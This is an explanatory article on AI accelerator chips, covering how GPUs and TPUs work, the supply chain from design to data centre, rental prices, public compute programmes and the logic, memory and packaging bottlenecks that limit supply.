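# Secure access to advanced AI chips and the security of their supply chain

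## What AI accelerators are and what secure access to them means

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic in artificial intelligence models. The best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and AMD sell, and Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Companies use thousands of accelerators to create models like those behind chatbots, and more to answer users' requests. Engineers call the amount of calculation available or used "compute". Very few firms can make the most advanced accelerators, and each chip passes through several companies, often in several countries, before it reaches a data centre. Secure access means that people with a lawful need for these chips can get them and keep using them, and that the chips are sound. Shortages, export rules, smuggling and sabotage can all undermine it.

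### What an accelerator does differently

The ordinary processor in a laptop or server is the central processing unit, or CPU. For every calculation, it loads values from memory, works on them and stores the result back, as Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains. This makes a CPU flexible enough to run a word processor, control a rocket engine or handle bank transactions, but slow at bulk arithmetic, because fetching a number from memory takes much longer than multiplying it.

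The computation in AI models is mostly matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices gives one entry for each pairing of a row from the first with a column from the second, found by multiplying their numbers pair by pair and adding up the products. For example, the row (1, 2) and the column (5, 7) give 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. In a neural network, the type of model behind modern AI, one matrix typically holds the incoming data and the other holds the weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* calls the basic step, a multiplication followed by an addition, the most frequent operation in modern neural networks.

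Matrix multiplication suits specialized hardware because no entry of the result depends on any other, so thousands of small arithmetic units can work on it at the same time. It also uses each input number many times. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds on only 2n² input numbers. With n = 1,000, that is a billion multiply-adds on two million numbers, and each number is used in a thousand of them. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online guide to running large models, gives this ratio of calculations to data as the reason TPUs are such powerful accelerators.

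A GPU gets its speed from its large number of arithmetic units. According to Google Cloud, it can do about ten times the work of a CPU on a typical training job. Nvidia's GPUs also contain tensor cores, circuits that operate on small blocks of a matrix (four numbers by four, for example) instead of single numbers. A TPU is more specialised. Its core is a grid of multiply-add units, 256 by 256 in recent versions, with each unit wired directly to its neighbours. The chip loads weights into the grid and streams data through it. Each unit passes its running total to the next, so the grid doesn't need to access memory during a matrix multiplication. This design makes the TPU less flexible, and it cannot run a word processor, for example.

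How much of this speed a user gets depends on how many items the chip processes at once. Nvidia's guide gives the example of a neural network layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Processing 512 items together involves 315 arithmetic operations for each byte moved to or from memory, compared with 1 for a single item. The guide's example chip, the older V100, can perform about 139 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. The large batch therefore keeps the arithmetic units busy, while the single item leaves them idle nearly all the time because data arrives too slowly.

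### Training and inference

Training creates a model. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output was, and works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error. It adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this for an enormous number of examples. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer, without changing the weights.

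Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, estimate the computation needed to train a large model with a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At its peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second, a single Nvidia A100 accelerator would need roughly 640 years to do this. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of accelerators connected by fast links. Training chips also need large memories and high precision for adding up results, according to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), whereas chips that only do inference generally do more work per watt.

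Producing one answer with a trained model takes far less compute than training it, but users ask for answers all day. Inference on a language model has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the accelerator processes the user's whole prompt in parallel, much like the large batch in Nvidia's example. In the second, called decode, it produces the reply one token at a time and has to read the weights from memory again for each new token.

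How To Scale Your Model calculates how long it takes to read the weights of a 200-billion-weight model spread over 32 fourth-generation TPUs. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 400 gigabytes, so each chip holds 12.5 gigabytes and needs about 10 milliseconds to read its share. Generating each token takes at least that long, however fast the chips do arithmetic. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. The benefit is limited because each conversation also needs its own store of intermediate results (the key-value cache), which the chip re-reads at every step. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model, Patel and Singh calculate that this cache would take 43 gigabytes at a length of 128,000 tokens, in addition to 140 gigabytes for the weights.

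Different users need different kinds of access to accelerators. A company training a leading model needs thousands of linked chips for one long job. A hospital running a finished model may need only a handful, but it needs them every day. A fast chip may also be useless to the hospital if it has too little memory.

### The parts of a finished unit

The AI "chip" that a data centre installs is an assembly of parts from different makers. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, now shipping in volume, is one example. Most of the figures below come from Nvidia's technical description of the Vera Rubin platform.

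- The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Rubin has two, and the full chip has 336 billion transistors.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips in stacks beside the logic die, which hold the weights and other data and deliver them quickly. Rubin carries up to 288 gigabytes and can move up to 22 terabytes a second.
- The package joins the logic dies and the HBM into one unit. In the leading form, CoWoS from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit in enough connections, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains.
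- The server board connects the packages to a CPU and to power, cooling and the network. Nvidia puts two Rubin GPUs and one CPU on a board, and links 36 such boards into a rack that works as one large accelerator.
- Firmware is the low-level software, stored on the device, that starts the hardware and controls it before any of the owner's programs run.

Whoever controls a device's firmware may control everything that runs after it, and a manufacturer can replace firmware long after the sale. Firmware is easy to overlook because it has no separate place on the board. It also runs on chips other than the GPU. Nvidia lists secure boot and firmware authentication, which check the software a device loads as it starts, among the features of the rack's network chip.

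### From design to data centre

OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* divides chipmaking into design, wafer production, fabrication, and a final step of assembly, testing and packaging. Making an accelerator takes more steps, because memory is added along the way and because almost nobody can use a packaged chip on its own.

The supply chain begins with a chip designer such as Nvidia, which decides what the chip must do, plans its circuits and tests the design before manufacture. Design needs little heavy equipment but accounts for about half of the value the semiconductor industry adds, according to a 2021 industry estimate cited by the OECD. The designer sends its plans to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, and TSMC is the main example. The foundry builds up the circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are blank silicon discs made by materials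 firms such as Shin-Etsu in Japan. Meanwhile, a memory maker such as SK Hynix in South Korea produces the HBM.

Packaging joins the two. TSMC packages the leading accelerators, and specialist firms such as Amkor also package and test chips. Testing matters commercially as well as technically because some dies and packages always fail. The share that work is called the yield. The packages then go to a contract manufacturer, such as Foxconn or Wistron, which builds them into boards, servers and racks.

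These steps can also happen outside Asia. Windows Central's *NVIDIA to manufacture AI supercomputers in the U.S. for the first time* described a plan under which TSMC would make Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, Amkor and SPIL would package and test them there, and Foxconn and Wistron would build the machines in Texas. Part of that plan is now in place. Headlines that Nvidia collects on its website report the opening of Wistron's Fort Worth plant in July 2026 and, two days later, a $1.5 billion packaging deal with Amkor.

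Finished machines can pass through other companies on their way from Nvidia to the people who use them. The *Business* chapter of Nvidia's annual report lists server makers, system integrators (firms that assemble computer systems for clients) and distributors among the company's direct customers. Distributors such as TD Synnex buy from manufacturers and resell to other companies, while freight carriers move the goods. Finally, a data-centre operator installs the racks and supplies power and cooling. Some operators keep the compute for their own use, and others, such as Google Cloud, rent it out. Many users of accelerators therefore never own or see one.

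Nvidia announced on 1 December 2026 that it was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. Park Ji-eun (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, converts this into 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks of HBM a month, at 72 GPUs a rack and eight stacks a GPU. The GPUs and memory all change hands several times. A delivery can stall at any handover, and at most handovers somebody has physical access to the goods.

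### Supply security and hardware security

Supply security is confidence that a buyer can obtain, keep and lawfully use accelerators when needed. Hardware security is confidence that a chip does what it was designed to do, does nothing else, and protects the data on it. People often use "chip security" for both, which causes confusion because a buyer can have one without the other.

Nvidia's H20 is an example of a trusted chip that customers could not freely buy. Nvidia designed it to comply with the American export rules for China at the time. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to export the H20 there, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, as TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports. The chip itself had not changed, but a Chinese customer who trusted it and could pay for it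 might still be unable to get it.

A buyer can also have supply security without hardware security. Suppose a hospital buys accelerators that a reseller has in stock, at a fair price and with no legal obstacle. The chips arrive on time and run at full speed, but somewhere between the factory and the reseller, someone replaced the firmware with a version that copies patient records to an outside address. The hospital could not detect this from the machines' performance.

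The two can also conflict. A buyer who cannot get chips from the manufacturer's usual partners may turn to sellers whose stock has an unclear history, which raises the risk of getting altered chips. Buying from only one trusted supplier lowers that risk but leaves the buyer with no other source if the supplier runs out or loses its licence.

Secure access in the full sense requires five conditions to hold together:

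1. The chip exists. Somebody must have made enough of them, which depends on the scarcest component and not on the average one. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three major HBM suppliers had effectively sold out.
2. The user can afford it, either by buying or by renting. A university can fail here while the factories are running at full capacity.
3. The law allows it. The answer may depend on who the user is, where the chip will stand and how powerful it is, and it can change after the order, as it did for the H20.
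4. It arrives unaltered, meaning that the hardware and firmware match what the designer intended.
5. It stays safe in use. Delivery settles very little here, because firmware updates, other customers on a shared machine and people with access to the building can all create new dangers for as long as the chip runs.

The first three conditions belong to supply security and the last two mainly to hardware security. A company that owns its accelerators can, at least in principle, inspect them on delivery, but a company that rents them can see the machine only through a network connection. For the fourth and fifth conditions, the renter must therefore either trust the operator or get evidence from the chip itself that the operator cannot forge.

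## Who needs accelerators and how scarce supply is shared out

A university class, a weather service and a company like OpenAI all need accelerators, but the amounts they need differ by a factor of millions. Users usually measure these amounts in GPU hours, each of which is one accelerator running for one hour.

### What different users need

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the main US public programme, describes a modest request for 150 students who each need a large GPU for ten hours a week during a two-week final project, a total of 3,000 GPU hours.

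Molecular research can take far more computing. According to Blockchain News, a University of Michigan team built MIST, a family of AI models for studying molecules, using a 40-GPU Nvidia cluster and another 200,000 GPU hours on the Polaris supercomputer. A laboratory with 64 similar accelerators would need about 130 days to do the Polaris portion alone. If a job that long stops unexpectedly, the team loses all work done since it last saved the model. If the team loses the machine, it may have to wait months for another.

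A weather service that uses a trained AI model needs very little compute, but needs it at fixed times every day, because a late forecast is of little use. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single TPU. Training the model took much more compute. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that it used 32 TPUs for about four weeks, or roughly 21,500 chip-hours. An interruption during training only delays the next version.

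Medical imaging and cyber defence are harder to quantify. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a progress report from the US National Science Foundation, describes a University of California San Diego project on brachytherapy, which treats cancer with a radiation source placed inside the body. The project's model analyses images of cervical tumours and nearby organs to predict how a treatment plan would affect the surrounding tissue. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the same public machines to test whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. NSF doesn't say how many chips either project used or estimate what an outage would cost. At a clinic, an outage would probably take up staff time, because specialists would have to go back to planning by hand, and NSF presents the tool partly as help for clinics that are short of specialists. For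 a security team, an outage would give attackers more time while its tools were down.

### When a rented model is enough

Many of these users don't need to control any hardware. A teacher who wants students to try a chatbot, or a company that wants its documents summarised, can pay a provider for each request. Three needs are harder to meet this way.

- Sensitive data. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside service. Applicants to the US programme must declare health information and export-controlled code, and the programme includes a secure environment for analysing federal statistics.
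- Guaranteed capacity. A provider can raise its prices, limit requests or withdraw a model. A weather service with a daily deadline needs a contract that reserves machines for it, or machines of its own.
- Research on the models themselves. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University, lets scientists examine the calculations inside large language models. An ordinary paid service returns only the model's answers, so this work needs the weights and a machine to run them on.

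Users don't always need to own a machine to control it. A researcher who studies a model with published weights can rent a whole machine for a month and examine everything in it. Renting is riskier for the hospital, because whoever runs the machine may be able to reach the data on it.

### How the chips are divided

Makers cannot quickly produce more accelerators when demand jumps, partly because memory is in short supply, so buyers have to queue, with the largest cloud companies at the front. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has said several times that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue.

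These companies keep some chips for their own products and commit others to AI developers. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so nobody else can rent those chips for years. Some owners also rent out chips they don't use. SpaceX, which now runs Elon Musk's AI business, lets Anthropic and Google use part of its capacity.

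Smaller customers rent what remains from a large cloud company or a "neocloud", a newer firm that specialises in renting out GPUs. They can reserve machines for a fixed term, pay by the hour, or take cheaper "spot" capacity that the provider may reclaim at short notice. The capacity available to them can run out quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a surge in demand for GPUs in spring 2026, as Anthropic's sales soared, newly funded AI companies sought chips and more people ran open models. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market, but Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour*, from an investor news service, also reported that existing customers were keeping their capacity, which left little for new ones. Foreign renters may also face export rules.

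Public programmes work outside this queue. They select projects by application, and most charge the chosen users little or nothing.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used accelerator from 2022, by comparing top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. The figures are uncertain because Epoch has to divide Nvidia's sales among buyers using analysts' figures and the buyers' capital spending, and its data miss some owners. Google alone holds around a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, and its own TPUs make up about three quarters of that share, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

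The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million, although OpenAI owns very little of that hardware. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. At full speed, OpenAI's fleet could supply the 200,000 GPU hours that the MIST team used on Polaris in about seven minutes.

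Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably still goes to users other than the leading developers, but warns that those developers could take a much larger share within a few years.

### What renting costs

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the posted prices of 17 GPU models at 75 providers. In November 2026 the median on-demand price for models released since 2024 was $5.45 an hour, up from $2.12 in October 2024. The median for models from 2020 to 2023, which include the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for the oldest models fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Each median covers the offers listed that month, so some of the change may come from a different mix.

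Rental prices can also change faster than a university can plan. The investor Tunguz reported that the hourly rent for Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later.

Prices vary widely even for a single chip model. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s renting for $1.38 to $12.29 an hour in July 2026. Much of the gap reflects what comes with the chip. The cheapest offers tend to be single GPUs from small providers or spot capacity, while the most expensive are eight-GPU machines from the largest cloud providers. A training job that needs many linked GPUs may not be able to use the cheapest offers.

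A university group that wants 64 H100s for 90 days needs 64 × 24 × 90 = 138,240 GPU hours. Monmouth University, citing NSF's financial report for the 2025 fiscal year, puts the average NSF award at $260,362 and the share of proposals funded at 19%. The table compares the cost of renting the GPUs with the average award.

| Price used | Per GPU hour | Total rent | Multiple of the average award |
|---|---|---|---|
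| Lowest H100 price, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $1.49 | $206,000 | 0.8 |
| Market median for the H100, November 2026 (Narahari) | $3.39 | $469,000 | 1.8 |
| Amazon's prepaid blocks, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | $825,000 | 3.2 |
| Google's on-demand list price, July 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $11.06 | $1,529,000 | 5.9 |

The lowest and prepaid prices come from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). The median comes from Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a guide on the website of Akash, which rents out GPUs. At the median price, the whole award would pay for 50 days, with nothing left for salaries, storage or failed runs, and every idle day would waste about $5,200.

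The comparison depends on whether the average award of $260,362 covers the whole grant or a single year, since NSF reports award sizes both ways. If it covers a single year, a three-year grant would total about $781,000, and the median rent would equal 60% of that.

### Public programmes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024, connects American researchers and teachers with public and donated computing. The federally supported machines that Dahan and colleagues list contain 1,360 H100-class accelerators and about 900 older A100s, but NAIRR projects share some of these with other users. Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, use AI in the project and publish the results openly. They submit a proposal of up to three pages, which reviewers assess in a roughly monthly cycle. Successful applicants hear within three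 months and must use their allocation within 12 months, so they can lose computing time if a long interruption occurs.

NAIRR had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026 (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That month NSF committed $35 million over five years to a permanent operations centre for the programme. The money doesn't add accelerators, because NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) rules out buying or running the hardware that researchers use. NAIRR also depends on private donors, and in January 2026 it listed the offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service as "on pause".

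EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, is setting up 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with technical help for users (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Companies can choose among three levels of access, according to LUMI, the supercomputer centre in Finland. Beginners get a small amount of computing time within two working days. Experienced users can get up to 50,000 GPU hours, with approval in four working days. Anyone who needs more applies for large-scale access at set dates. Small companies and start-ups pay nothing, while other industrial users may have to pay, according to Granted, a company that helps applicants find grants. Publicly funded scientists have a separate route to free access, but EuroHPC JU warns that high demand may limit access to some parts of the machines.

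The UK's AI Research Resource limits how much computing time each kind of applicant can request, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Researchers from any UK organisation can request up to 10,000 GPU hours for three months, and small companies up to 20,000. Larger projects in priority fields such as medicine and fusion can request between 50,000 and 1.4 million. The UK government set aside up to 8 million GPU hours for the 2026 call for these larger projects, which is enough for 160 projects at the minimum size or five at the maximum. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that the main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, supported around 1,000 projects in its first year, and that its director said demand had been "pent up".

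The IndiaAI Mission enrols private cloud companies' GPUs in a shared pool and subsidises the rent. By March 2026 the pool had 38,231 GPUs at around ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour, and the mission had approved 190 projects, according to NewKerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Start-ups, universities and public bodies can apply. The government pays the full cost of compute for companies building general-purpose models and 40% for other work, as Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported. Few applicants have won the full subsidy. India's Press Information Bureau reports more than 500 proposals and 12 start-ups selected in the first two rounds.

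The number of GPUs in the pool is a poor guide to how much people use it. The personal website veda.ng, which checks the mission's claims against parliamentary records, found that the mission had received ₹4 billion of its approved ₹104 billion by February 2026, and that the records did not show use matching the size of the advertised pool.

Canada publishes a more direct measure of unmet demand. In its 2025 competition for public computing time, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) awarded 84% of the ordinary processor time that applicants requested, but only 31% of the GPU time. Applicants may request more than they need when computing time is free, but that is true for ordinary processors too, so the gap between the two figures is good evidence of a shortage of GPUs in particular.

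### The case for public provision

Supporters argue that without public machines, a few companies would decide which AI research happens. They say work with little commercial value, such as studying pests on small farms or checking a company's model for flaws, would lose out to customers who can pay more. NSF says many of its projects would have been difficult or impossible without public machines. The worked example supports this for medium-sized projects, since a job that is tiny by OpenAI's standards can cost more than a whole grant.

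The rental market may already serve some of these users. Older GPUs are cheap, and some are getting cheaper, so a group that can work with a few A100s or tolerate interruptions may not need a public programme. Renting is a weaker alternative for projects that need the newest chips, whose median price has more than doubled in two years. Sudden price changes are also difficult for a laboratory to manage on a fixed grant.

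Smaller and more efficient models let researchers achieve more with each GPU hour, so others expect cheaper models to close the gap. But better open models also attract new users, and SemiAnalysis names them among the causes of the spring 2026 price rise. Accelerators therefore may not become easier to rent even as the cost per answer falls.

Remote services suit people who only need a model's output, and they spare small colleges from running machines they have no staff for. The costs can still surprise users. At a meeting covered in the American Institute of Physics (AIP) policy news, a Georgia Tech representative described a researcher who used up an institute's $1,000 monthly ChatGPT budget in one day after switching to a more advanced model. Research that requires access to a model's internal calculations can't be done through these services at any price.

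Another objection is that public support is justified but may be better spent on something other than chips. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) argues that the number of GPUs was never NAIRR's main constraint, and that researchers at smaller universities instead lacked a clear place to apply and someone to ask when a job failed. NSF's decision to fund an operations centre fits this view, though Granted has a commercial interest in helping people apply. Canada's figures suggest that better support would not be enough there, because people who did manage to apply received less than a third of the GPU time they wanted.

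Public programmes are also far too small to compete with the leading developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that all the compute NAIRR had allocated in its early phase could have trained a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. Public programmes can realistically support research that needs tens or hundreds of accelerators. If a government pays for this access through a long-term order for new machines, it can give manufacturers a reason to expand. A subsidy for renting accelerators mostly changes who gets the existing chips, and may push up the price for everyone else.

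## How logic, memory and packaging limit the number of accelerators

The number of accelerators that makers can ship depends on the supply of working logic dies, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and capacity on the advanced packaging lines that join them. Each comes from different factories, none of which can expand quickly. When one runs short, adding more of the other two doesn't increase the number of finished accelerators.

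### Printing the logic die

A foundry starts with a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects part of the circuit pattern onto the film. Developing the film exposes some areas of the wafer, where other machines etch the surface, deposit metal or insulation, or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The foundry repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, with the transistors at the bottom and their wiring above. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical dies, ready for testing and cutting.

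Epoch AI estimates that foundries make the logic dies about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, and that the dies are packaged about 8 weeks before. In a more detailed methodology, Epoch AI uses 10 weeks for logic, measured from the completed wafer to shipment. Testing and cutting take one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. An order for extra chips therefore takes months to fill, even when every factory has spare capacity.

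### Why large dies often fail

Stray particles and small processing errors leave defects scattered over the wafer, and a single defect can ruin a die. A simple formula estimates the yield, the share of dies that work:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Their product is the average number of defects on a die, and the exponential gives the chance that a die has none. The formula assumes that defects land at random and that any defect ruins the die.

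With a defect density (D) of 0.1 per cm², a die of 8 cm² has 0.8 defects on average and a yield of about 45%. A die of 4 cm² has 0.4 defects on average and a yield of about 67%.

A maker can get the same logic area by joining two of the smaller dies, and it gets more working processors if it tests the dies before joining them, because a bad die then doesn't waste a good one. Without that testing, the chance that both dies work is 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%, the same as for one large die. With 800 cm² of silicon, a foundry could make 100 large dies and get 45 working processors, or make 200 small dies and get 134 that work, enough for 67 processors. The maker would lose this advantage only if about a third of the joined processors failed in assembly.

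Makers also have to join dies when a processor needs more than about 8.6 cm² of silicon, the largest area onto which a lithography machine can project the pattern in one exposure. Nvidia's Rubin joins two dies of nearly the maximum size, so it gains area but keeps the low yield of a large die. AMD builds its accelerators from a larger number of smaller dies.

Yields for advanced dies typically range from 50% to 85% and fall as die area grows, according to Epoch AI's methodology. Yields can be higher than the formula predicts because designers include spare circuits. If a defect hits one of the many identical blocks on a die, the maker can switch that block off and still sell the die.

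### Stacking the memory and joining the parts

HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The memory maker grinds DRAM wafers thin, runs vertical metal connections through the dies, and bonds 8 or 12 dies on top of a base die that communicates with the processor. A fault in one layer can spoil the stack. If each layer succeeded 99% of the time, 92% of 8-layer stacks would work, but only 89% of 12-layer stacks. Makers therefore test the dies before stacking them and the whole stack afterwards.

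TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), is named for the order of its steps. TSMC places the logic dies and HBM stacks on a wafer of interposers, the layers of silicon wiring that connect them. It then cuts the interposers apart and mounts each one on a substrate, a small circuit board that brings in power and data. A final test checks the complete unit for faults that appear only when all the parts work together.

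Packaging failures are expensive because they usually waste good logic dies and memory, but they are fairly rare. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, puts the packaging yield above 98%. Epoch AI assumes 95–99% for the older version of CoWoS and a little less for the more complex version in Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Packages are also getting larger. Zhang (2026) reports in *台积电法说会*, written for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, that TSMC now produces packages with five times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area. By area alone, a wafer fits at most 16 packages of the current size, but only 5 of the largest planned size. A packaging line that doubles its wafer output may therefore not double its accelerator output, although each larger package does more computing.

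### The scarcest supply sets the total

An accelerator like Rubin needs two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one place on a packaging line. With L working logic dies, H working stacks and P packaging places, the output is:

accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of (L ÷ 2, H ÷ 8, P)

Suppose that in one month a maker has 240,000 logic dies, 800,000 memory stacks and capacity to package 110,000 accelerators. The logic dies are enough for 120,000 accelerators and the memory for 100,000, so memory sets the limit. The maker starts 100,000 units and, at a 98% yield, ships 98,000. Having 20% more logic dies would not increase output, and having 20% more memory would increase it by only 10%, because packaging would then become the limit.

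Designers can respond by putting less of the scarce part in each accelerator. If the 800,000 stacks have 12 layers each, the same DRAM dies could make 1.2 million stacks of 8 layers, enough for 150,000 accelerators with a third less memory each. Packaging would then again set the limit, at 110,000. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that some customers were reducing their stacks for this reason, and that newer DRAM dies hold more data, which makes up for much of the loss (Dong 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, Wallstreetcn).

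The rule is less exact over short periods because companies keep inventories. Nvidia held about 700,000 finished H200 accelerators at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. The rule also leaves out smaller inputs. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) found that the packaging shortage had spread to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials, any of which could limit the number of accelerators instead.

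### How much of each supply AI chips use

Companies rarely publish how many wafers or memory stacks they buy, so Epoch AI uses revenue, prices and inventories to estimate how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon produced. It multiplies these numbers by the parts in each chip, adds an allowance for failed units, and divides by an estimate of world supply. The supply estimate for logic is based on TSMC's revenue and estimated wafer prices. The estimate for HBM is based on memory makers' figures for the size of the market, and the one for CoWoS on industry reports of capacity, since TSMC doesn't disclose it.

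Epoch AI found that the four designers took over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phones, laptops and many other products also use advanced logic, so an AI company that needs more can outbid the makers of those products. It has few rivals to outbid for HBM or CoWoS, so it has to wait for suppliers to expand.

Epoch AI has also reported that the CoWoS share eased to 80–85%, which seems to conflict with "over 90%". Most of the difference comes from timing. In the methodology's quarterly estimates, the share was 98% in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then fell to 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three quarters as TSMC added capacity. That gives about 87% for calendar year 2025. The "over 90%" estimate covers accelerators shipped in 2025, which were packaged about eight weeks earlier, so it includes the last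 weeks of 2024, when capacity was very tight, and misses some of the capacity TSMC added in late 2025. The two calculations also treat inventories differently.

The remaining 16% of capacity includes other chip designers' share and errors in the estimates, so it doesn't measure idle capacity. Epoch AI warns that the figure for early 2025 is especially fragile, but its annual estimates are more reliable. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's 192,000. The gap is wider for Google's chips in 2025, at 81,000 wafers against JP Morgan's 96,000, although the bank's figure may include chips for other companies.

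Spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, by the same method.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |

Memory accounts for about two thirds of the increase. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of the cost rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The two shares could overlap if every price were at the unfavourable end of its range, but the rise is still likely. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 has 288, so switching from one to the other would more than triple the demand for memory even if Nvidia sold the same number of chips.

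### From packaging to memory to 3 nm logic

Packaging limited the number of accelerators in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC responded by raising its CoWoS capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, according to the industry reports that Epoch AI uses.

HBM then became scarcer, even though American export rules cut off most sales to China and freed some supply for US designers. Nvidia's newer chips needed more memory, and the four designers' share of HBM supply rose from around two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI noted that by May 2026 large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

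Advanced logic has become a third constraint because the main AI designers are all moving to the same TSMC manufacturing process. TSMC calls it N3, or 3 nanometres, but the name refers to a generation and doesn't measure any part of the chip. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, estimated in March that AI products would take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 12%, which covers a wider group of processes in an earlier year. AI designers will find it harder to gain supply by outbidding phone makers, because phones will use so little of the N3 output.

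TSMC could still ease the shortage in the short term by shifting wafers from smartphones to AI. Moving a quarter of the N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 could yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, according to Chiam and colleagues, though those GPUs would also need HBM and packaging.

TSMC can't expand N3 quickly because it first has to build more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines. It expects a second plant in Arizona to start production in the third quarter of 2027 and an additional N3 plant in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028. In October 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (Zheng, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, Yicai).

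Packaging also remains scarce. Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing" in March, but in July Wei called it "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that N3, the newer 2 nm process and CoWoS were all still in short supply in September. TSMC has little reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't produce, so wafers and packaging may stay scarce together. Designers can have Amkor and similar firms do part of the packaging, and Google and Amazon are starting to use a rival packaging process from Intel.

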